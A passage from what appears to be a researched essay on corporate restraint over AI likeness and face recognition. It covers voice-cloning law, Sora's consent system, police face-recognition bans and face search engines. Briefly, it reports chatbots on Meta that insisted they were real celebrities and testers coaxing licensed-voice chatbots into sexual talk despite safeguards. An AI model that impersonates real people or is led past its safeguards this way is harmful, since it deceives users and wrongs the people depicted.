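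The two rulings left a good deal open for AI companies because they concerned singers in advertisements and did not address selling software that lets other people do the imitating. The Tennessee General Assembly addressed both points in its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act. *Suspicious Minds*, by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Act's definition of "voice" includes a simulation. The firm thinks the definition might even cover human impersonators such as cover bands.

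Under the Act, people can sue over unauthorised advertising, over knowingly publishing someone's voice or likeness without permission, and over supplying certain tools. *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*, from another law firm, Manatt, quotes the wording on tools, which covers technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. An app that only imitates one singer would fit that description. A general voice-cloning service could argue that it does not, because it copies whichever voice the customer supplies.

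Congress has considered a national version since 2023 without passing one. In May 2026 lawmakers introduced the NO FAKES Act for the fourth time in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June. But on 30 September Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). In late November Bryan Lourd, who runs the talent agency CAA, was still asking Congress to pass NO FAKES (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

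The committee's text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual control over "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated versions of their voice or appearance. A company that published a replica knowing it was unauthorised would owe $25,000 per work or, if greater, the victim's losses plus the company's profits from the replica. Online platforms that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill has exceptions for news, documentary, satire and parody. Makers of general-purpose tools would not be liable for replicas their customers publish, unless they designed or marketed the tool to copy specific people without permission.

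The bill would also have prevented OpenAI from defending Sky's resemblance to Johansson as a coincidence. It excuses a "purely coincidental" resemblance only if the person resembled has no public recognition or their likeness has no commercial value. Johansson is publicly recognised and her likeness has commercial value. She would still have had to show that people could readily identify the voice as hers and that OpenAI knew this or deliberately avoided knowing it.

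Free-speech objections have slowed the bill more than opposition from AI companies. YouTube and TikTok support it, while NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid penalties (*AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. The requirements for contesting a removal support these critics, since a user would need a notary to witness their signature in person, a heavy burden for someone defending a joke video.

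### What Sora planned and what complaints changed

OpenAI launched its video app Sora, built on the model Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, more than a year after the Sky dispute. This time the company had a consent system ready. To appear in videos, living people recorded themselves speaking and moving so that OpenAI could verify their identity and capture their likeness. They chose who could use their likeness, and could later withdraw permission or remove videos. OpenAI said it would block other depictions of living public figures.

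OpenAI planned much weaker protection for copyrighted characters and the dead. Film studios had to opt out to keep their characters out of Sora, and users could depict historical figures without anyone's consent. Videos of well-known cartoon characters spread at once. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman announced that rights holders would get more control, closer to the opt-in system for living people. OpenAI may have expected to tighten the rule eventually, but it launched with the looser one and changed it under pressure.

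The protection for living people also sometimes failed. Users made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. Cranston took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's written policy had required consent from the start, so the complaint changed how well the company enforced the policy rather than the policy itself.

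Four days earlier, OpenAI had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, after users made what the company called "disrespectful depictions" of him. It also said that representatives of other historical figures could ask to have those figures excluded. This left families to discover the videos and object, so the policy offered very little protection to dead people with no organised estate.

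In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora, but the deal excluded actors' faces and voices. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app. Video generation is expensive and OpenAI was narrowing its range of products, so the closure does not count as restraint over likeness. It also came too early to show whether the repaired consent system would keep working for years.

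### Paid voices alongside unpaid imitations

In September 2024 Meta gave its AI assistant the voices of Judi Dench, John Cena, Kristen Bell and two other actors. It paid for the voices, reportedly millions of dollars. But in August 2025 Reuters found chatbots on Meta's platforms that posed as Johansson, Taylor Swift, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez without their permission. Some insisted they were the real person, and many flirted with users.

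Users had made many of these bots with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. Meta's rules banned direct impersonation but allowed parody, and the company blamed poor enforcement. It deleted about a dozen bots shortly before Reuters published. Under NO FAKES, a disclaimer would not excuse an unauthorised replica, so a company would have to show that a bot was parody and not just labelled as parody.

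ElevenLabs has made licensing a larger part of its business. It signed up the estates of Judy Garland and James Dean in 2024, and announced deals with Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey in November 2025. It also opened a marketplace where companies can ask rights holders for permission to use a famous voice. Besides keeping a list of barred voices, ElevenLabs now has a commercial reason to police imitations, because a free copy of Caine's voice would undercut the one it sells.

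A licence does not guarantee that a company will respect its limits. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that testers had got Meta's chatbots to hold sexual conversations in licensed celebrity voices, although Meta had assured the actors that it would prevent this.

### How far lawsuits and licences explain the restraint

A firm gives up less profit by not imitating a famous person if it can license a voice instead. With the invented values used earlier, a firm that would forgo a profit of V = 10 by holding back a feature will release it if D is only 5. Suppose a licensed voice would earn 7 of that 10 after the actor's fee. Refusing to imitate anyone without permission then costs the firm only 3, which is less than 5, so it holds back. A fairly modest threat of a lawsuit can therefore deter unlicensed imitation, as long as someone suitable is willing to sell.

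Companies backed down quickly, which fits this explanation. OpenAI suspended Sky four days after talks with Johansson's team began. It gave up very little, since ChatGPT still had four other voices. Nobody could offer OpenAI a similar bargain over voice cloning in general, because the potential victims are millions of strangers and no agent can license all their voices.

The threat of being sued did not stop OpenAI from launching Sora with loose rules for characters, or Meta from hosting imitations of some of the most famous women in the world. Both companies acted after people complained or reporters asked questions. This suggests that famous people's power does more to shorten violations than to prevent them. The best evidence of prevention is Sora's consent system for living people, which OpenAI introduced after the dispute over its Sky voice.

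The market as a whole has shown less restraint than the large American companies. In February 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance released a video model, Seedance 2.0, and a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon spread online. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards after studios and SAG-AFTRA protested. When someone imitates a star with a downloaded voice model, there is no company to complain to. It is still hard to find a major company that openly sells an unlicensed imitation of a star.

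### People who are not famous

The rule from Midler's case covers only widely known voices, so it offers almost nothing to an ordinary person. Tennessee's law protects any individual, and NO FAKES would do the same nationally. NO FAKES would also let victims obtain a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Its fixed payments would matter more to ordinary people than to Johansson, who could point to her usual fee. A private person whose likeness has no market price could still claim $5,000 per work when suing an individual.

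Even so, the bill fits a celebrity's problems better than an ordinary person's. It targets replicas made available to the public, so a cloned voice used to defraud someone in a private call may well fall outside it. Fraud is already illegal, but the victim has to find the caller. The bill's protection for general-purpose tools would probably also shield services like the one that let Consumer Reports clone an employee's voice after ticking a box.

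A model can produce a star's face from a name alone because the star appears throughout its training data, but it usually can't do this for a private person. Private people lose that advantage once a product accepts uploaded photographs, as happened when users had xAI's Grok sexualise pictures of people. Sora's consent rule covered private people too. When the rule failed to protect Cranston, a union and several agencies could get OpenAI's attention, but someone without that backing has to rely on a reporting form.

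The actress who voiced Sky was not famous. She had agreed to let OpenAI use what she called "just my natural voice", and said that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as their voices stayed in its products, so the withdrawal of Sky, which satisfied Johansson, may have cost the actress income.

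## Did the bans on selling face recognition to police hold?

People whom police wrongly identify with face recognition usually can't get the company that made the software to change it within days, as famous people could with other AI products. But in June 2020, during nationwide protests against police racism, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all announced, within four days of each other, limits on selling face recognition. Amazon still bars American police departments from using its software in criminal investigations, and Microsoft does not appear to have lifted its ban. IBM later won a contract to build a face-matching system for British immigration officers and police. The bans made little difference to what police could do, because most forces bought face recognition from other companies.

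### Checking one face or searching millions

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. It then scores how similar two lists are. The user chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match.

One-to-one matching checks a face against a single identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a passport gate compares a traveller with their passport photo. One-to-many matching compares an unknown face with every face in a database to identify the person. Police mostly want one-to-many matching, because they have a picture from a security camera but no name.

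Searching a database gives face recognition software many more chances to be wrong than unlocking a phone does. Suppose the software matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. A stranger who picks up someone's phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. But Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million face records, according to POST, the British Parliament's science research office. At the same error rate, a search of the whole database would produce about 165 wrong matches. Requiring a closer match reduces that number, but the software then misses the right person more often. Many police systems instead list the most similar faces for an officer to review. Such a list contains faces even when the database has no picture of the person being sought, and in a very large database the closest stranger may look a lot like that person.

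In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to compare members of Congress with a database of mug shots. The software wrongly matched 28 of them to people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold for a match too low (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*). The ACLU had used the default setting of 80%, so police officers who never changed it would have risked the same kind of false match.

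### The audits behind the pressure

Much of the pressure on the companies came from research on a different task, guessing a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service run by the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets of faces contained few dark-skinned women (4.4% in one US government benchmark), so a classifier could score well on average while often getting them wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves.

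The three products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women. To check whether poor photographs from some countries explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the skin types varied, and found much the same pattern. The pictures in the full set were well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, and the researchers expected more errors on everyday pictures.

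*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) checked whether naming the companies had made a difference. Its tests, run in August 2018, covered the same three products and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
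| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon's error rate in 2018 was close to what IBM's and Face++'s had been before the audit was published. This suggests that publishing companies' error rates leads them to make improvements, but five companies are a small sample, and without 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether they were improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers would use, so their scores may have improved more than their products' general accuracy.

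Amazon objected that guessing gender is not the same as identifying someone, and it was right that neither audit measured how often a police search returns the wrong person. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of how well 189 algorithms identified people. When comparing two photos, many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. When they searched a database for a face, false matches were most common for Black women. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

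That last result matters for how long a ban should last, because a company that stops selling face recognition over bias no longer has that reason once engineers fix the bias. Many campaigners also objected to accurate face recognition, because police could use it to follow people around. Vanian reported that when Amazon announced its pause, Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future predicted that the company would spend the year making the software more accurate and therefore a better surveillance tool.

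### What the companies promised

Google made its decision in December 2018 and never had a police product to withdraw. The other three companies acted shortly after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, on 25 May 2020.

| Company and date | Promise | Exceptions | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2018 | No general-purpose face recognition from its cloud business | None announced | Google works through "important technology and policy questions" |
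| IBM, 8 June 2020 | No more sales or updates of general-purpose face recognition or analysis software | Support for existing clients | None |
| Amazon, 10 June 2020 | No police use of its face recognition | Groups working against human trafficking and child exploitation | One year passes |
| Microsoft, 11 June 2020 | No sales to US police departments | None announced | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

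IBM's promise was the broadest because it applied to every kind of customer. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced it in a letter to members of Congress, which also opposed the use of any company's face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He did not define "general purpose", a phrase that later became important. An IBM representative said the company had made its decisions over several months and had already told customers, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). IBM therefore probably began leaving the business before Floyd's death, although it announced the decision afterward. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, a commentary that reprinted the letter, described a practical motive as well as a moral one, since IBM would avoid lawsuits and boycotts over a product open to abuse.

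Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules. It made exceptions for the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children and for two anti-trafficking organisations, Thorn and Marinus Analytics. Marinus works with the police, so officers could still benefit from Rekognition indirectly.

The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reports that Microsoft had no American police customers for the software to give up. Its president, Brad Smith, had been asking for legislation for two years, and a Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had failed twice. He also warned that a boycott by responsible companies could backfire if they "cede this market to those that are not prepared to make a stand". His warning was accurate, but it also served the interests of Microsoft, which wanted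 a law it could accept while activists wanted an outright ban.

### IBM's contracts in Britain

About two months after its letter, IBM agreed a £7 million deal with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for police and immigration. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would supply a platform for police to search several databases. Officers could use it to run the Police National Database's existing face-matching algorithm, so IBM was providing access to face recognition without selling its own.

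IBM's next contract brought it much closer to face recognition. On 28 June 2023 the Home Office awarded IBM a contract worth £54.7 million, including possible extensions, to build and run a system for matching fingerprints and faces (Home Office, 2023). The notice divides the project into five stages, and the early ones deal mostly with fingerprints. Stage 3 adds face matching for immigration and prepares for its use by police, and stage 5 is "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case". The initial term runs until June 2028.

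IBM denied that this broke its promise. Its spokesman told Wilding (*IBM promised to back off facial recognition*) that the company still did not offer general-purpose face recognition, and that the British system was not used in mass surveillance. He added that the system could not take in video, which police would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. It would compare photographs of suspects with a database.

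That is still one-to-many matching. When IBM asked the US government to restrict exports in September 2020, it described these systems as the type of face recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance" and racial profiling. Campaigners from Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK told Wilding that the contract contradicted IBM's earlier commitments.

IBM can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its promise. A system made for one government is arguably not "general purpose", and Krishna's letter referred to "IBM facial recognition", whereas the face-matching algorithm may come from another company. In the contract notice, the matching engine is a separate component, and Biometric Update reported that the Home Office planned to use an algorithm from the French company Idemia in its new national face-matching service. But the promise was much narrower than it sounded,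 and few people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving face recognition would have expected it to build a police matching system three years later.

### The agencies that Amazon's ban leaves out

In May 2021, Amazon extended its one-year ban "until further notice" without giving a reason, according to Engadget's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial recognition software*. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* noted that Congress had not passed any rules and did not seem close to doing so. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension and argued that the threats from police use were the same as a year earlier.

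Amazon's ban was still in force in May 2026. The service terms of AWS, its cloud business, barred police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison "in connection with criminal investigations", but exempted searches for missing people.

The passage just before the ban in the same terms sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses face recognition. It must also get an independent review, such as a court order, before putting a particular person under sustained surveillance, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm.

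These conditions would have no purpose if the ban covered every agency that investigates crime. The simplest explanation is that Amazon bars "police departments" but allows other law enforcement agencies, such as the FBI, on conditions. The conditions could also be meant for when Amazon lifts the ban. Amazon has not said which explanation is correct.

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of using Rekognition. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department clarified whether the FBI had access to its face recognition features. Rekognition can also find objects and text in pictures, so the disclosure does not prove that the FBI used it to search for faces.

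According to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, the Justice Department's list of AI projects for 2025 included a plan for the US Marshals Service, which handles federal prisoners and hunts fugitives, to index the faces in its prisoner records with Rekognition. The software would compare each new entry with the existing faces to find people with more than one record. This is one-to-many face recognition by a law enforcement agency, but it may well fall outside the ban because it is for record-keeping and not for a criminal investigation. The project was not yet in use, and AWS did not comment to FedScoop on whether it would break the ban.

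Amazon has kept its promise about local police for more than six years. It never clearly promised to keep face recognition from the federal government, though readers of the 2020 headlines might have assumed it had.

### What Microsoft and Google did next

Microsoft's promise has a similar gap. Smith ruled out sales to "police departments", which did not obviously include the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency. Within a week of his announcement, the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell face recognition to the agency from 2017. By 2023 Microsoft's website was more explicit, prohibiting use of its face recognition service "by or for state or local police in the US", as Wilding reported. That left out federal agencies and foreign police.

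Microsoft extended its restrictions in other respects. From June 2022 it required new customers to apply before using its service to identify people. In May 2024 it updated the terms for the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, some of which can analyse images. The new terms barred their use for face recognition by or for American police departments. They also barred police anywhere in the world from using the models for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. An early version of the terms appeared to bar American police from using the service at all, but Microsoft said this was a mistake and quickly corrected it.

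The 2024 terms are good evidence that Microsoft took its promise seriously, since it could have argued that its 2020 ban on selling face recognition software did not cover general-purpose AI models. Microsoft does not appear to have lifted these restrictions since. The ban sounded temporary, but it has become more or less permanent because Congress has not passed the national law that Smith set as the condition for ending it.

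Google's 2018 decision also seems to have held. Its cloud service can detect faces in pictures, but Google does not offer customers a general tool for identifying people by their faces. In 2019 it introduced a limited exception, a tool that recognises celebrities, for media companies it approves.

Google did drop a related promise in February 2025. Its AI principles of June 2018 had listed uses it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It removed the whole list, along with a similar pledge about weapons. The deletion did not put a face recognition product on the market, and the old wording had let Google decide which norms counted. But Google would no longer have to explain how selling such a product to the police fitted its own published rule.

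### Who sold to the police instead

The companies that made the promises had never been the main suppliers. Many American police agencies used software from NEC of Japan or from Idemia and Cognitec in Europe, and a smaller number worked with Amazon, according to a Georgetown University researcher quoted in the Inquirer's *IBM quits facial recognition, joins call for police reforms*. NEC, Idemia and Cognitec sold mainly to governments and businesses, and most people had never heard of them, so a consumer boycott would hardly have hurt them. Neither Gender Shades nor its follow-up had tested their products.

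The American start-up Clearview AI went further than any of them. Most police systems search mug shots or driving-licence photographs, which the state already holds. Clearview copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites without asking the people in them, and built a search engine that could find a person's other photographs and the pages where they appeared. When The New York Times revealed the company's methods in January 2020, Clearview claimed to have about three billion images, and more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year. It attracted many of them by giving free trials to individual officers, sometimes without their superiors' knowledge. By 2022 it claimed to have over 20 billion images.

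Clearview's early users included employees of large shops and banks as well as police, according to a leaked client list that BuzzFeed News obtained in February 2020. The ACLU sued Clearview that May under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law, and the two sides settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to give or sell most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States access to its face database. It also agreed to deny access to all Illinois customers, including state and local police, for five years, and to stop offering trials to officers without their employers' approval.

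The settlement made Clearview give up most business customers but let it keep nearly all its police customers, whereas under the 2020 bans Amazon and Microsoft refused police departments and kept selling to approved businesses. The settlement does not count as voluntary restraint, because a court can enforce it, but it did more to keep a dangerous product from the general public than any of the voluntary promises. It changed very little for police outside Illinois. FedScoop reported that the US Marshals were still using Clearview in the Justice Department's list for 2025, though the department stated that a match was only a lead and never grounds for action by itself.

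European regulators also fined Clearview tens of millions of euros for collecting images of people's faces without a legal basis. The company has contested or ignored most of the fines, and they have not stopped its American business.

### How much police use face recognition

Nobody publishes a full count of police face recognition searches in the United States. Georgetown researchers estimated in 2016 that police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, a figure Buolamwini and Gebru cited in their audit. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside companies' services before requiring any training. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC that year that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software, but this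 was the company's own figure.

Local numbers can be much smaller. Detroit's police had spent an estimated $1.8 million on their face recognition system since 2017 and used it in 117 investigations in 2020, according to Biometric Update.

Britain has better figures, and they show rapid growth. Face searches of the Police National Database rose from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021, then jumped to 85,000 in 2022 after an algorithm upgrade, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. More recently, police were running over 25,000 a month, according to Home Office guidance cited by techUK, a trade association. That is about 300,000 a year, or 15 times the 2021 figure. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales also used live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. American companies' decisions to stay out of this market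 left no British force without a supplier.

Known mistakes are rare by comparison, but serious for the people involved. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, after software matched his old driving-licence photograph to a blurry image from a shop camera. They held him for about 30 hours. The software came from another company, DataWorks Plus, so Amazon's and Microsoft's bans would not have protected him. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, not the software. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based only on a face recognition result.

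The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025, and more cases have come out since. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that face recognition led to them, and many defendants plead guilty or have their charges dropped before anyone finds out. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches led to arrests.

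Governments have responded unevenly. By the end of 2024, about 15 American states had passed laws limiting police face recognition. In Britain, the Home Office announced plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026). Such rules apply whichever company made the software, so they can cover suppliers that the voluntary bans did not.

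### A company that depends on the police

Restraint is harder for Axon than for Amazon or Microsoft, because police are its main customers. It is the largest American seller of police body cameras and also makes the Taser stun gun. A body camera with face recognition could identify the people in front of an officer and check for wanted people on every patrol.

Axon set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018, and in June 2019 the board advised it not to put face recognition on body cameras. The board judged the technology too unreliable to justify this use and said it should at least work equally well across races and genders first. It also argued that no police force should adopt face recognition without open public debate. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras "at this time" but planned to continue research. Government Technology's *Microsoft Joins Rising Chorus Against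 Facial Recognition* listed surveillance, accuracy and racial bias among the company's concerns.

The decision outlasted the board. Nine of its 12 members resigned in June 2022 after Axon, against the board's advice, announced plans for Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the drone project and later set up a different advisory group.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers wore them, and the software checked the faces of people they encountered against a watch list of about 7,000, including people with warrants for serious crimes and people police had marked as dangerous. Officers received no alerts during the trial, and staff reviewed the possible matches later to see how well the system worked. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch,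 and argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019.

Better accuracy satisfies only part of the board's advice. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the original board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment of the privacy risks on the day they announced the trial, too late to review it beforehand. Axon has not broken its promise outright, because the promise applied only "at this time" and this is a trial rather than a sale. But Smith has said that lessons from the trial could guide later tests in the United States.

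Axon held back face recognition for more than six years, though its own customers might have bought it. This may have been easier because its main rival, Motorola Solutions, held back too. Motorola could build face recognition into its cameras but says it has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. In terms of the earlier example, Axon gave up V, the profit from the feature, but avoided L, the customers it might have lost if Motorola had launched first. If Axon now turns its trial into a product, Motorola will have to decide whether to keep holding back and risk losing customers to Axon.

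### What the bans cost

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM gave up very little. Microsoft had no American police customers. Face recognition earned IBM little or no revenue, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Biometric Update. Amazon never disclosed how many police departments used Rekognition, but SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at least two, in Florida and Oregon. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the Oregon customer, a county sheriff's office, had paid about $700 to load its photographs and then about $7 a month for searches. A thousand such customers would have paid Amazon about $84,000 a year in search fees, when its annual sales were $280 billion.

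When V is close to zero, even a small expected loss from release, D, is enough to make a company hold back. In June 2020 D was large, since employees, investors and civil rights groups were pressing the companies to stop. The bans are therefore weak evidence of whether these companies would give up a profitable product. They do show that a company can keep a promise that gives up little revenue long after the public has stopped paying attention, which sceptics had doubted. Greer had called Amazon's pause a "public relations stunt" and expected the company to lobby for weak rules and then return to the market, but Amazon has not resumed sales to police departments.

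IBM's British contract was worth £54.7 million over eight years, or less than £7 million a year, which is tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $60 billion. The contract is therefore weak evidence that companies abandon restraint when there is real money to be made. IBM may have thought that the contract was compatible with its promise, or that a British contract would attract less criticism than an American one.

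Amazon and Microsoft have mostly kept their promises, within the limits they set. Google has kept its product off the market but dropped a broader pledge, and IBM kept, at most, the literal wording of its promise. The market outcome depends on whether police forces, rather than the general public, could get face recognition, and they could get it from several companies throughout.

The bans may still have slowed the spread of face recognition among small police forces. Detroit spent $1.8 million on its system, which a rural sheriff could not afford, while Amazon charged that office in Oregon less than the price of a lunch each month. If Amazon had kept selling at that price, many more small departments might have signed up. But they could also try Clearview for free, and its database was far larger than any collection of local mug shots.

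## Why have large companies not sold products that name strangers?

Google, Meta and OpenAI don't offer ordinary people a service that names strangers from their faces, although police have always been able to find a supplier of face recognition. Google has had the technology since at least 2011. Fear of lawsuits and public anger explains much of this restraint. For years the companies also had little to gain because few people wore a camera on their face, but that reason has weakened. EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and makes smart glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. In June 2026 journalists found that Meta had already put face recognition software on its customers' phones.

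### Early refusals at Google and Facebook

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said Google had built a tool that could identify people by their faces but had decided not to release it. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who has written a book about face recognition, says in *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) that Schmidt called it the only technology Google had built and then held back. He thought it was too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's.

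In 2013, Google also announced that it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass, its early glasses with a camera and a small display, until it had strong privacy protections in place. Glass sold poorly and Google stopped offering it to consumers in 2015, so the rule cost the company very little money.

Facebook's engineers built something similar. In Hill's account, one of them wore a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap at a meeting in early 2017, and the phone spoke the name of the colleague he was looking at. In 2019, reporters asked Facebook about an internal app that identified people through a phone's camera. The company confirmed that the app had existed, but said that only employees could use it and that it recognised only employees and any of their friends who had turned on face recognition.

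Recognizing colleagues in a demonstration is much easier than naming anyone on a street. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, as in the earlier police example, a device that stores 500 faces would give a wrong name for about 5 of every 1,000 strangers its owner passed. A device that searched 100 million faces would find about 1,000 wrong matches each time it scanned someone. Poor accuracy may therefore have been part of the reason for holding back in 2011, though Schmidt spoke only of misuse.

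By 2021 quality was probably less of a concern. The engineers at both companies believed their tools could name any face, according to a summary of Hill's reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That year Andrew Bosworth, who runs Meta's work on glasses and later became its chief technology officer, told employees that using such a tool to recognise someone at a dinner party was "hugely controversial". He said that whether to make it widely available was "a debate we need to have with the public".

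### What photo tagging cost Meta

Facebook had offered a narrower kind of face recognition since 2010. When a user uploaded a photograph, the software compared the faces in it with stored templates of known faces and suggested which friends to tag. Users in Illinois sued under BIPA, and Facebook settled in 2020 for $650 million. The case covered roughly seven million people, so even the law's lower damages of $1,000 each would have come to about $7 billion.

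In November 2021 Facebook's parent company, which had just renamed itself Meta, shut the system down and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. Meta called this a "company-wide move to limit the use of facial recognition", according to Road to VR's *Meta’s Reported Plan to Add Facial Recognition to Smart Glasses*. The Illinois settlement had allowed Facebook to keep the feature for people who opted in, so Meta gave up more than the case required.

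Three months after the shutdown, the Texas attorney general sued Meta over the years when the feature was running, under a state biometric law that only the attorney general can enforce. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Together the two cases cost it more than $2 billion over a feature that earned no money directly.

Meta's 2021 announcement left room for the company to use face recognition again, although many people took it as a promise to stop for good. Meta kept the underlying software and said the technology could still be valuable for narrow purposes such as unlocking a device. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. Both uses fit the exceptions it had described in 2021.

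### OpenAI's limits on naming faces

When OpenAI taught GPT-4 to interpret pictures in 2023, it discovered that the model could also name some well-known people from their faces, because their photographs and names appeared together in its training data. The model could rarely name a private person, and it had no database of faces to search.

Blind people were among the first to use the model, through Be My Eyes, an app that also connects them with sighted volunteers. In July 2023 Hill reported that the app had stopped describing faces for at least one user, who had valued the descriptions. OpenAI worried about privacy and about the comments the model might generate on people's looks. Biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Europe gave the company another reason for caution.

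OpenAI published its test results that September, when it let ChatGPT users upload pictures. It had tested the model on photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, and found that it could make the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone. It also asked, as an open question, whether a model should be allowed to identify a public figure such as the mathematician Alan Turing from a photograph.

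OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. They also forbid real-time remote identification in public places for law enforcement. A customer could still argue that the rules permit recognition of people who have agreed to it. OpenAI appears to have kept to its restriction, but this is only a content rule, which the company could relax at any time. The model was also never a serious rival to a face search engine.

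### Services that search for strangers

Members of the public could already identify strangers with a phone app in 2016. Fortune (2016) described FindFace, a Russian app that let people photograph someone on a bus and find their identity on the spot. The app searched profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. Its maker suggested using it to send a friend request to someone attractive, and men were using it to track women. The maker closed the public version in 2018 and concentrated on governments and businesses.

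PimEyes, a website created by two programmers in Poland, has lasted longer. A user uploads a photograph of a face and gets back other pictures of what seems to be the same person. Allyn reported that it finds photographs many people did not know existed, such as ones that show them in the background at a restaurant. A subscription cost about $30 a month in 2022. PimEyes told customers to search only for themselves but had no real way to enforce this, much like the voice-cloning companies that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent. According to Allyn, stalkers had used such tools by 2023.

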